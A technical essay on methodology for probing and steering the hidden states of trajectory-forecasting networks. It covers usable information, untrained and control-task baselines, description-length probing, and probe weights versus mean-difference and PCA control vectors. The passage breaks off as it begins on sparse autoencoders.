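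"Linearly separable to a measured degree" describes the findings better than "neural collapse". If the speed classes had collapsed, a car at 26 km/h would have nearly the same hidden state as one at 49 km/h, and probe accuracy cannot show that the states are this similar.

### Usable information

A high score shows only that one kind of probe can recover one label from a model's hidden states on one dataset. Changing the kind of probe, the label or the dataset requires a new measurement.

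The dependence on the kind of probe has a formal treatment. Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, point out that by this measure an encrypted message reveals as much as the plain text, since unlimited computation could decrypt it. They replace the unlimited observer with a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, a fixed set of models that the observer may use. For a hidden state $X$ and a label $Y$, they define

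$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right],$$

where $f[x](y)$ is the probability that model $f$ assigns to the correct label $y$ after seeing $x$. This is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any model in the family can reach. The usable information is the improvement over the best prediction made without seeing the hidden state at all:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

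A linear probe estimates the second term when $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of softmax regressions. The first term depends only on how common the classes are, and is 1.47 bits for the speed classes on Waymo. If a probe reached a cross-entropy of 0.25 bits, the hidden states would contain at least 1.22 of the possible 1.47 bits of linearly usable information about the speed class. Accuracy alone is not enough to calculate this amount, because it doesn't measure how confident the probe was. Reporting cross-entropy as well would make results easier to compare across datasets with different class shares.

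For linear regression, Xu and colleagues show that usable information equals R² times the label's variance when the family consists of normal distributions with a fixed spread. The R² of a regression probe is therefore the share of the label's variance that a linear readout can account for. They also bound the error from estimating usable information on a finite sample. For linear models, this bound halves when the number of examples quadruples.

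Usable information can grow from one layer to the next, although Shannon information cannot. In the encryption example, decrypting the message creates usable information for a reader who can't break the code. The concept of usable information gives a precise account of what Alain and Bengio observed in ResNet-50.

A linear probe's R² can also be zero when the hidden state determines the label completely. Suppose that a hidden state stores a car's velocity as an eastward component $v_x$ and a northward component $v_y$, which together give the speed, $\sqrt{v_x^2 + v_y^2}$. If cars head equally often in every direction, whatever their speed, neither component is correlated with speed, and the best linear probe has an R² of zero. The hidden state still contains the speed, but a linear probe can't recover it. Wayformer rotates the frame so that each car's heading lies along the first axis. If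 the hidden state stored velocity in that frame, the first component would equal the speed of any car moving in the direction it faces, and a linear probe could recover it perfectly. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a label encoded in a strongly nonlinear way can have high mutual information with the hidden state but low usable information.

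The rotation in this example happens before the network runs, so learning does not contribute to the high score in the second case. The same work also defines a conditional version of usable information, which measures what a hidden state adds beyond a second variable. When that variable is the model's input, it measures how much the network's computation adds for a linear probe, though some of that gain could come from the architecture, even with random weights.

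## Did training put the feature there?

HPTR receives the speed of every agent at every past step, so a probe may find speed in its hidden states only because the layers passed the input along. The probe is also trained, and could have learned to compute speed from other information. The forecasting model has learned to represent speed only if its own training explains the result. Most of the comparisons that separate these cases come from language research, where probes are common. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews that work and its methodological limits.

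### Probing the raw input

The simplest comparison is to fit the same probe to the model's input. HPTR's input includes current speed, so a linear regression can just copy it, and no hidden state can do better. The original RedMotion receives positions instead, but the raw input may still be enough. In a frame aligned with the car, the speed in metres per second of a car driving straight ahead is ten times the difference between its last two x-coordinates, a weighted sum that a linear regression can compute.

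A hidden state may also score the same as the raw input while containing different information. Take the label "will brake within three seconds". Suppose that the past track reveals half of the braking cars, those already slowing down, and that a hidden state from a layer with access to traffic lights reveals the other half. Two separate probes would score the same, and subtracting one score from the other would give zero. *Conditional probing* (2021) proposes giving the second probe both the baseline $B$ and the hidden state $H$. The result is the conditional version of usable information,

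$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(H \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, H),$$

which counts only what the hidden state adds to the baseline. For continuous labels such as speed, this amounts to the gain in R², as *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) points out. That work also divides the gain by the headroom, the difference between what the full input $I$ allows and what the baseline already provides:

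$$U = \frac{R^2_{B,H} - R^2_B}{R^2_I - R^2_B}.$$

If the baseline is HPTR's own speed input, the headroom for current speed is zero, and the hidden state has nothing to add.

Even a gain over the raw input need not come from training, because layers with random weights compute something too.

### Probing an untrained network

Random layers preserve a surprising amount. Suppose a layer has $n$ units that compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^\top x)$, with every weight drawn from a standard normal distribution. Multiply the output of each unit by that unit's own weight on speed, $w_{i,s}$, and average:

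$$\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{i,s}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^\top x) \approx s.$$

For any input, the ReLU lets through about half of the units, which explains the factor of two. The contributions of the other measurements cancel on average. With 128 units this estimate is rough, but fitting a probe will give better weights.

Probes often do no better on trained networks than on untrained ones. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that had learned to generate molecules and an untrained copy of it, using the same 32,054 molecules. For drug-likeness, the trained network scored 0.586 and the untrained one 0.581, and the two scores differed by no more than 0.036 for any property. Training had clearly changed the network, since only the trained version could generate good molecules, but the probes didn't detect the change.

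A single untrained copy is an unreliable reference. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which tested networks for brain recordings, found that the scores of two random copies of the same network differed by 0.030 on average and by up to 0.115. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) probes 100 random copies and tests whether the trained network falls outside their range. This can also show when a small difference is larger than random variation would explain. In one of its experiments, a language model encoded spatial information only slightly better than the random copies, but by the last layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations.

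If the probe scores the same on the trained and untrained networks, its score is not evidence that the network learned the feature. The trained network may still use the feature, and training may have rearranged it in ways the probe does not detect. A higher score on the trained network means that training made the feature easier to read. A lower score means that training discarded part of the feature or stored it in a form that is harder to read.

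### Random labels and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed the possibility that a probe learns the task itself instead of reading out a feature already in the model. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model, to label each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. These labels follow no linguistic rule, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones.

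A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was slightly more accurate on the real task, but it could have reached much of that score by memorising words.

Selectivity also distinguished ELMo from an untrained network more clearly than accuracy did. The linear probe reached 96.6 per cent accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 per cent on an untrained network given ELMo's word vectors, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe relied more on word identity in the untrained network and more on learned properties in ELMo.

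*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. The paper's own type of probe looked highly selective in other tests but still scored 74.5 per cent on a control task. A probe can memorise words only if it can recognise them from the hidden states, so the control score depends on the hidden states as well as the probe.

Control tasks that give each word a fixed random label rely on words recurring, so they need some adjustment for traffic, where individual road users do not recur. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) designs its controls around a shortcut its probes could take. The probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a language model's chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could rely on position alone.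 One control gives each position a random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. For a motion encoder, the equivalent of the second control would be to shuffle the speed labels among agents of the same type at the same time step. Any accuracy above the majority-class score would then come from agent type and time step.

For speed as a number, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) offers a measure called probe error reduction. It is one minus the ratio of the probe's error to the error of a probe trained on shuffled values. A probe trained on shuffled speeds can do little better than guess a constant. In the earlier example with six road users, the mean absolute error was 3 km/h for the probe and 14.3 km/h for the best constant, so the reduction is about 0.79. But complete shuffling leaves no recurring pattern to memorise, so this is a weaker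 test than giving each word a random label.

Control tasks can expose a probe that memorises, but they cannot show that the forecasting model learned anything, since the linear probe was fairly selective even on the untrained network. A linear probe that only reads speed carried from HPTR's input through random layers would be selective too.

### Probe size and description length

Larger probes tend to hide differences between networks because, given enough labels, a large probe can reach high accuracy on any hidden states that preserve the input. Hewitt and Liang raised the selectivity of their one-layer probe from 4.5 to 16.6 by cutting its hidden units from 1,000 to 10, which lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular remedy, did not reliably improve selectivity.

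Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, avoid the choice of a probe size by measuring how much effort a given accuracy takes. They imagine a sender who knows the hidden states and the labels, and a receiver who knows only the hidden states. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block goes out without any prediction, at $\log_2 K$ bits per label for $K$ classes. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. The total length is

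$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S}\;\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{block } j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_j(y_i \mid h_i)},$$

where $h_i$ is the hidden state that goes with label $y_i$, $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first of the $S$ blocks, and $q_j$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before block $j$.

Suppose there are 10,000 speed labels in four classes, with blocks that end at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labels. The first 100 labels take 2 bits each. On one network, the probe needs 0.4 bits per label after training on 100 labels and 0.25 after 1,000, so the total is 200 + 360 + 2,250 = 2,810 bits. On a second network, the probe needs 1.2 and then 0.5 bits per label, so the total is 200 + 1,080 + 4,500 = 5,780 bits. The two probes might end up equally accurate with all 10,000 labels, but learning speed from the second network takes about twice as many bits.

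In Voita and Titov's experiments, this measure distinguished cases that were hard to tell apart by accuracy. On ELMo's lowest layer, their probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3 per cent) than on real ones (93.7), but the random labels took 302 kilobits to encode and the real ones 173. On parts of speech, the probe's accuracy was 97.8 per cent with a trained ELMo layer and 95.7 with a random one, while the code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. A second version of the method, which includes the complexity of the probe's weights in the code length, gave similar results.

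A short description length shows that a feature is easy to find. Speed is also easy to find in HPTR's raw input, so description length, like accuracy, has to be compared with the result from an untrained model.

### Ninety vehicle models and their untrained copies

In *What Do Latent Predictive Vehicle Representations Retain?*, Spotorno, Leal Filho and Fröhlich (2026) made this comparison for models of a single vehicle's dynamics. Their data came from the driving simulator IPG CarMaker, which recorded 22 signals every 20 milliseconds. Six were the outputs of interest: two position coordinates, yaw angle, forward speed, sideways speed and yaw rate. Three were the driver's commands (steering, accelerator and brake), and the other 13 included wheel speeds and accelerations.

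An encoder turns half a second of these signals (550 numbers) into a latent state of 64 numbers. A predictor then predicts the latent state half a second and one second later, given the commands in between. Training compares these predictions with encodings of what the vehicle actually did. It never requires the model to reconstruct speed or position.

The team trained separate models for six simulated vehicles, among them an electric car and an open-wheel racing car. One automated driver drove them all around the same 2.6-kilometre circuit. There were five training conditions:

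- A used a standard set of starting points and requested speeds.
- B used a more varied and generally faster set.
- C and D repeated A and B, but the predictor did not receive the future commands.
- E repeated B, but with the commands blanked out in the encodings that the model had to predict.

With three random seeds for each combination, this made 90 models. The table gives the average R² over the six outputs, as the range of the medians for the five conditions or as a single median:

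| Readout | Trained encoder | Untrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (ridge) | 0.913–0.931 | 0.928 |
| Two hidden layers of 128 units | 0.968–0.974 | 0.984–0.988 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 0.985 | 0.992 |

With the two-layer readout, the untrained encoder scored higher than the trained one in 89 of 90 pairs. The pairs are not independent, since they share 36 untrained encoders, but the direction of the result is hardly in doubt. The difference is small, and in a subset of 12 pairs the median gap shrank from 0.015 to 0.005 with the largest readout. Linear readouts showed almost no difference. The two-layer readout scored 0.999 on the raw signals.

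Untrained encoders also kept similar situations together better than trained ones did. Spotorno and colleagues found the 30 nearest neighbours of a moment in the latent space and in the space of the six outputs, then measured the overlap between the two lists. It was 26 per cent for trained encoders and 30 per cent for untrained ones, compared with less than 1 per cent expected by chance.

Spotorno and colleagues attribute the R² of 0.97 to the inputs and the architecture. The last column of the table shows why it should not be taken as evidence that the models had learned the physics of driving. Training did affect the forecasts. With the varied driving data, access to future commands (B compared with D) raised the R² of one-second forecasts by 0.067, while the R² for reading out the current outputs changed by only 0.003. As with the molecule generator, the probes were insensitive to what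 training had achieved.

### Accurate forecasts, wrong responses

The second finding matters to anyone who would use such a model to choose a steering or braking command. Spotorno and colleagues restarted the simulator from the same initial condition, changed one command slightly for up to half a second, and compared the effect in the simulator with the model's prediction.

For changes to future commands, the predicted effects after one second were only 32 to 50 per cent as large as the real ones. They also pointed in a different direction. The cosine between predicted and real effects was between 0.17 and 0.46, where 1 means the directions match and 0 means they are unrelated. The relative error was about 1, the same as if a model had predicted no effect. For changes to past commands, the predicted effects were five to nine times as large as the real ones.

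All 90 models predicted the latent state one second ahead better than a baseline that assumed no change, but only 30 beat the corresponding baseline for the physical outputs. Poor forecasting does not explain the wrong responses, though, because the relative error for future commands was still 0.996 in the condition E cases where the forecast beat both baselines.

The errors were large enough to affect decisions. In 40 test cases, the model chose among five to seven nearby commands based on the outcomes it predicted. On a scale from 0 for the best available command to 1 for the worst, its choices averaged 0.549 in condition B and 0.575 in condition E. Keeping the original command averaged 0.194 and worked better for all six vehicles in both conditions.

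A short example from Spotorno and colleagues shows why a small forecasting error guarantees nothing about responses. Suppose a command $x$ has no effect on the outcome, so the correct prediction is always zero, but the model predicts

$$f_n(x) = \frac{\sin(n^2 x)}{n}.$$

A sine never exceeds 1, so the error is at most $1/n$. The derivative, which describes how the prediction responds to a small change in the command, is

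$$f_n'(x) = n\cos(n^2 x),$$

and at $x = 0$ it equals $n$. With $n = 100$, the forecast is never off by more than 0.01, but the predicted effect of a tiny change in the command is 100 times the change, when the true effect is zero. As $n$ grows, the forecast becomes perfect and the response becomes infinitely wrong.

The example proves that response errors can be arbitrarily large however accurate the forecasts are, but the vehicle models probably fail because of their driving data. If a driver always brakes before the same bend, a model can predict the slowdown from the car's position and learn little about what the brake pedal does. Rapid ripples are a less likely cause because they should make the error depend on the size of the change in the command, and for future commands it barely did. The responses were also too weak, not too strong.

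Spotorno and colleagues trained a conventional network to forecast the six outputs directly, which offers a partial check. It forecast far better than the latent predictor, with an R² of 0.985. Its responses to future commands pointed in roughly the right direction (a cosine of 0.76) but were about 30 per cent too large. The data therefore seem to explain part of the problem and the latent predictor the rest. These results come from noise-free simulation of one route and one driver, with responses measured mainly in one scenario per vehicle.

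### Features that are missing from the input

The untrained reference is hardest to beat when the feature is an input. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied features that a network has to infer. In their simulation, a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. They trained networks to predict how the encoded scene would change, then fitted linear probes.

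Some of the networks received only video and had to infer the object's velocity. When they were trained to predict only the next frame's encoding, a probe recovered velocity with an R² of 0.30. When they also had to predict 4 and 16 steps ahead, R² rose to 0.64. Training with three separate predictions of the next frame, given the same total weight, raised it to only 0.39, so the longer horizon mattered more than the additional training signal. This makes sense because velocity barely affects an object's position in the next frame but clearly affects it 16 frames later. The networks shared their data and encoder design, so the improvement must come from training. An untrained copy would be needed only to measure how much of the initial 0.30 came from the architecture.

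How well probes could decode stiffness depended even more on the training target. Networks that received touch signals but did not have to predict them gave an R² of −0.01. Networks that had to predict touch from video alone reached 0.43, and those that both received and predicted touch reached 0.50.

Tan and colleagues then turned to recordings of a real robot and included an untrained network:

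| Network | Current force | Force 0.4 s later |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, force as input | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Trained, force as input and target | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Trained, force as input only | −0.16 | −0.10 |

For current force, the first two rows show the same pattern as the vehicle models. Training did help with future force, which is not in the input. The untrained network's score of 0.38 matched that of a small network given only the current force and pose, so it offered no more than those measurements. The trained network did about as well as a network trained directly on the full sensor history, which scored 0.46.

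In the simulation, how well a probe could read drag from a network did not show whether the network's forecasts used drag correctly. Probes recovered little information about drag from the standard network during periods of contact (an R² of 0.12), but its forecast distances for freely gliding objects shrank as drag increased, at almost exactly the right rate. In another network, trained to make drag easy to read, a probe recovered drag almost perfectly during free glides, but the forecast distances grew as drag increased when they should have shrunk.

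### When preserving an input is informative

Finding speed intact after training in the vehicle study is arguably still informative, because the model could have discarded it. The robot data support this. The network in the last row received force but did not have to predict it, and training reduced the force readout from 0.91 to below zero. Training therefore does not always preserve a feature, and an auditor who wants to monitor speed inside a network needs to know whether it survived, regardless of where it came from.

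There is also a theoretical reason to expect accurate forecasters to preserve what matters for the future. Spotorno and colleagues consider two situations whose latent states are a distance $d$ apart and whose future encodings are a distance $D$ apart under the same commands. If the predictor's error never exceeds $\varepsilon$ and it magnifies differences between latent states by at most a factor $L$, then

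$$D \le Ld + 2\varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d \ge \frac{D - 2\varepsilon}{L}.$$

An accurate predictor cannot give the same internal representation to two situations with clearly different futures. But in the trained vehicle models, the term $2\varepsilon/L$ was three to six times the typical distance between nearest neighbours, so this guarantee applies only to large differences.

A feature that survives in a network is stronger evidence of what training favoured if the network has room for only a fraction of its input. The vehicle encoder reduces 550 numbers to 64, but much of that input is redundant, because consecutive samples are nearly identical and several signals repeat the same information. Even random weights preserved the six outputs. The forecasting transformers expand a dozen or so measurements at each time step into 128 numbers. Speed would be hard to lose there by accident,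 though training could still suppress it.

### The references missing for RedMotion, Wayformer and HPTR

Taş and Wagner do not report probing the raw input or an untrained network, or running a control task, although speed and acceleration are among their models' inputs. Their probe accuracies therefore show that the features can be decoded, but not whether training contributed to this.

The similar scores across models and modules fit the idea that the features pass through the network from the input. On Waymo, the accuracies for speed and acceleration kept rising during training, which seems to suggest that the network learned these features, but the probes were learning at the same time. The first point on such a curve comes from an untrained probe on an untrained network, so it doesn't show how accurate a fully trained probe would be on that network.

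The missing experiment would take little compute. It requires perhaps twenty copies of each model with random weights, and linear probes trained to convergence on the copies, on the finished models and on the raw input. The forecasting models need no further training. A label that is not in the input, such as whether a car will slow down over the next three seconds, would be a better test of learning, with the car's past motion as the baseline. The robot results suggest that an effect of training is more likely to appear with such a label than with current speed.

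If probes were as accurate on the untrained copies as on the trained models, the control vectors would still change the forecasts as Taş and Wagner measured, because a trained decoder can depend on information that random layers would also have passed on. But there would be no reason left to read the accuracies as a sign of neural collapse, because neural collapse is a change that training makes to hidden states.

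## From a classifier to a direction

The weights of a linear probe for speed form a vector of 128 numbers. Whether this vector is the model's latent direction for speed depends on what that term means. It can mean the vector that gives the best estimate of speed when a hidden state is projected onto it, or the vector along which hidden states move, on average, as speed increases. The first is needed to monitor how represented speed compares with measured speed, and the second to change the represented speed or to find out whether speed and agent type share a latent direction.

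### Probe weights and class means

Let $\mu_+$ be the average hidden state of fast cars and $\mu_-$ that of slow cars. A softmax probe has one weight vector per class, and its preference for "high" over "low" is

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{high}}}{p_{\text{low}}} = (w_{\text{high}} - w_{\text{low}})^\top h + b_{\text{high}} - b_{\text{low}},$$

so its latent direction from low to high speed is $w = w_{\text{high}} - w_{\text{low}}$. A ridge probe for km/h has only one weight vector, which serves directly.

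The second kind of latent direction needs no classifier. For two classes it is the difference of means, and for a numerical label $y$ it is the average change in each coordinate per unit of $y$:

$$d = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h, y)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}.$$

A hidden state with two coordinates is enough to show how far apart $w$ and $d$ can be. Suppose that the first coordinate is on average 1 higher for fast cars than for slow ones, and that the second has the same average for both, so $d = (1, 0)$. Within each class, both coordinates have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. For normally distributed classes with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}d$:

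$$\Sigma^{-1}d = \frac{1}{1-0.81}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.9\\ -0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.9\end{pmatrix}.$$

The weight vector (1, −0.9) is 42 degrees away from the mean difference. The second coordinate has the same average for fast and slow cars, but it gets a large weight because it helps cancel noise in the first. When the second coordinate is unusually high, the first is probably too high as well, so the classifier subtracts 0.9 times the second to correct for it. If both classes are equally common, this correction raises accuracy from 69 to 87 per cent.

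The same weights are a poor guide to changing speed. Suppose just enough of $w$ is added to a slow car's hidden state to raise its probe score by the average gap between slow and fast cars. The required shift is (0.55, −0.50). The probe now classifies the car as fast, but the first coordinate has moved only 55 per cent of the distance between the classes, and the second has fallen by half a unit, a change unrelated to speed. If the decoder based its predicted distance on the first coordinate plus twice the second, the shift would make the forecast slower.

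Adding the mean difference $d$ makes the class means coincide along every latent direction, including the probe's. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) shows this for a language model, where adding the mean difference to the hidden states of negative examples brought them into line with the positive examples even along the weight vector of a logistic-regression classifier.

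### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists faced the same problem with classifiers for brain recordings. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish the weight vector, which they call a filter, from the pattern, a vector that describes how a signal appears in the data. In their simplest example, one sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the weights are 1 and −1. Anyone who read large weights as a sign of brain activity would wrongly conclude that both sensors measure the signal. In another example, the irrelevant sensor gets twice the weight of the relevant one. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut the wrong tissue.

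They also prove that every set of filters $W$ has exactly one matching set of patterns,

$$A = \Sigma_x W \Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1},$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the data and $\Sigma_{\hat s}$ that of the filters' outputs. For a single probe on hidden states with covariance $\Sigma_h$, this becomes

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_h w}{w^\top \Sigma_h w}.$$

In the two-dimensional example, multiplying the within-class covariance by (1, −0.9) gives (0.19, 0), which points along the mean difference. Using the covariance over both classes together gives the same direction. A researcher with a trained probe therefore needs only the covariance of the hidden states to convert its weights into a pattern.

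The filter and the pattern point the same way if the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variances. These conditions are unlikely to hold in a motion encoder, whose first layer computes 128 numbers from a dozen or so measurements. Standardising the coordinates, as is usual before fitting a ridge probe, equalises the variances but leaves the correlations unchanged. In the example, the variances are already equal, and the angle between the filter and the pattern is still 42 degrees.

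The penalty in ridge regression also affects the angle between the weights and the mean difference. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per data point, the weights in the example are proportional to $(1+\lambda, -0.9)$. The angle is 42 degrees without a penalty, 24 degrees at $\lambda = 1$ and 5 degrees at $\lambda = 9$. Researchers usually choose $\lambda$ for predictive accuracy, so the latent direction they get is partly a by-product of that choice.

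### Concept activation vectors

The use of classifier weights as latent directions became popular through Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To find a vector for "striped" in an image classifier, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish the hidden states of striped pictures from those of random pictures. The vector perpendicular to its boundary, which is the weight vector $w$ scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector (CAV) $v$. They then calculated how strongly the network's score $g$ for a class such as "zebra" responds to a small step along it:

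$$S = \lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{g(h+\varepsilon v)-g(h)}{\varepsilon} = \nabla g(h)\cdot v.$$

Their summary measure, the TCAV score, is the share of zebra pictures for which $S$ is positive. Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a vector, so they repeated the fitting, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and accepted a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5. They also fitted vectors between related concepts, such as striped and dotted textures. A vector from low to high speed is of this kind. In a forecasting model, $g$ could be the car's predicted travel distance.

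Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, tested whether such vectors point in the right direction. They added artificial features to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions. They then ran each image through the model with and without the added feature and subtracted one hidden state from the other to get the true shift. They compared this shift with the pattern, which for two classes is the difference of means, and with the weights of a support vector machine, a common linear classifier. The pattern was closer to the true shift in all 13 convolutional layers of the image classifier VGG16 and on all three datasets. The classifier weights were better at separating images with the feature from images without it, so Pahde and colleagues still recommend them for detection.

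The choice of vector also affected attempts to repair a network. Pahde and colleagues retrained VGG16 to make it less sensitive to changes along the timestamp vector. Before retraining, an attribution method traced 62 per cent of the network's decision to the timestamp. That share fell to 26 per cent when they used the pattern as the vector, but only to between 54 and 60 per cent when they used the weights of four types of classifier. In two other networks, the pattern's advantage was three percentage points or less.

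Their test would be easy to adapt to speed. One could take a car's recorded track, stretch the distances between its points by 10 per cent, adjust any speeds in the input to match, and run both versions through the model. The difference between the two hidden states is the effect of speed on the model's representation of that car, with the map, the other agents and the agent type unchanged. The difference of means between slow and fast road users averages out noise unrelated to speed, but it also includes everything else that differs on average between the two groups.

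### The first principal component of paired differences

Another method starts from pairs, each with one fast and one slow car, and their differences $\delta_i = h_i^+ - h_i^-$. If each car appears in exactly one pair, the average of these differences is $d$, however the cars are paired. Principal component analysis (PCA) instead finds the vector of length 1 along which the differences are largest overall:

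$$v = \arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert=1}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (v^\top\delta_i)^2.$$

*Representation Engineering* (2023), which applies this method to language models, recommends it for pairs that are alike except in the feature of interest. With random pairs, the result depends on the matrix

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top] = dd^\top + \Sigma_+ + \Sigma_-,$$

where $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ are the covariance matrices of the two classes. The first component is therefore a compromise between the mean difference and the variation within the classes.

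Centring can make this much worse. PCA usually begins by subtracting the average of the data, here the average difference $d$. This removes the term $dd^\top$ and leaves only the variation within the classes. The component then shows how cars in the same speed class differ most from one another, which may have nothing to do with speed. The two-dimensional example gives four different answers:

| Method | Latent direction | Angle from mean difference |
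|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 0° |
| Probe weights | (1, −0.9) | −42° |
| First component, uncentred | (1, 0.76) | +37° |
| First component, centred | (1, 1) | +45° |

The probe weights and the centred component are almost at right angles. If the class means were 5 apart instead of 1, the uncentred component would be 4 degrees from the mean difference, while the centred one would stay 45 degrees from it.

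*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers the ideal case, in which every pair differs by the same vector. The average difference then equals that vector. Centred PCA fails because subtracting the average makes every difference zero.

A simple way to avoid the problem, which *Representation Engineering* uses for some of its vectors, is to reverse the sign of every second difference. The average is then close to zero, so centring removes little. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for controlling language models, has an option to subtract each pair's midpoint from both of its members. This leaves $\delta_i/2$ and $-\delta_i/2$, which average exactly zero, so the result is the same as for uncentred PCA.

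The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, because $v$ and $-v$ fit the data equally well. *EasySteer* projects both classes onto $v$ and reverses $v$ if the positive class has the lower average projection.

### A comparison in language models

The largest comparison of these methods comes from language-model research. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) computed vectors for 500 concepts at each of four sites (two layers in each of two sizes of the Gemma 2 model), using 144 example texts per concept. It tested each vector on detection and steering. For detection, it measured the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. For steering, it added the vector to the hidden states while the model was writing. Another language model then graded the text on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency,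 and these grades were combined into a score between 0 and 2.

| Vector | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe weights | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| First component of differences, random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| First component of positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |

The difference of means and the probe weights are equally good at detection, but the difference of means scores more than twice as high at steering. Corrections for noise in the probe weights would explain this gap, but Wu and colleagues did not know the true latent directions, so the result does not establish that explanation. The steering scores are also all low, whereas asking the model to include the concept scored 0.894.

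The poor results for PCA do not directly apply to motion models. Wu and colleagues paired texts without regard to their labels, so many pairs contained two texts from the same class, which makes the concept harder to find.

### The control vectors of Taş and Wagner

Taş and Wagner use neither probe weights nor class means for their control vectors. They use PCA on differences, following *Representation Engineering*. The accuracy of their speed probe therefore describes a different vector from the one they add to the hidden states. Their procedure has five steps:

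1. Choose two opposing classes. The four pairs are low and high speed, decelerating and accelerating, turning left and turning right, and pedestrian and vehicle. Road users in other classes, such as those at moderate speed and cyclists, play no part.
2. Run the model on road users from both classes and store the hidden states from the last of the three modules in the motion encoder. Only the last time step counts, because it is closest to the start of the forecast.
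3. Subtract the hidden states of the first class from those of the second.
4. Apply PCA with a single component to the differences. The result is a control vector $V$ of 128 numbers.
5. To change a forecast, multiply $V$ by a chosen strength $\tau$ and add it to the hidden states at every time step, although the vector comes from the last one alone.

The paper doesn't specify some choices in steps 3 and 4. The first is which road users to pair. Slow road users outnumber fast ones, so one-to-one pairing leaves out some slow ones. The choice of pairs also affects what the component can contain. If a fast car is paired with a slow pedestrian, their difference includes agent type as well as speed. Pairing only road users of the same type would prevent this.

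The paper does not mention centring either. If Taş and Wagner formed random pairs and centred the differences, their vectors would reflect variation within classes, and vectors for different features could resemble each other for that reason alone. The speed vector changes predicted speed as intended, so an extreme version of this failure is unlikely.

Judging by the numbers Taş and Wagner report for RedMotion, the method without centring seems to work better on Waymo than on Argoverse 2. On Waymo, the variances of two classes add up to about 21. If 11.24 is the plain distance between class means, its square is 126, and the component would be at most 5 degrees from the mean difference. On Argoverse 2, the squared distance is 5.4 and the variances add up to 11.5, so there is no such guarantee. These are averages over pairs of classes, and individual pairs can differ a lot. The risk that the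 component is far from the mean difference is greatest for classes whose means are close together, such as moderate and high speed on Waymo. A vector between those two classes steered worst of the three speed vectors that Taş and Wagner compared.

The sign of the vector is a smaller problem, since one test forecast shows whether a positive $\tau$ makes a car faster or slower. The length is arbitrary too. Adding the difference of means once moves the mean for slow cars to the mean for fast cars, but a principal component has length 1 by definition, so its $\tau$ has to be calibrated against the forecasts.

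### Refining the vectors with a sparse autoencoder

Taş and Wagner's second version passes the hidden states through a sparse autoencoder (SAE) before it computes the differences. An SAE is a small auxiliary network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of learned vectors, most of them with a coefficient of zero. For a hidden state $h$, it computes the coefficients $s$ and a reconstruction $\hat h$:

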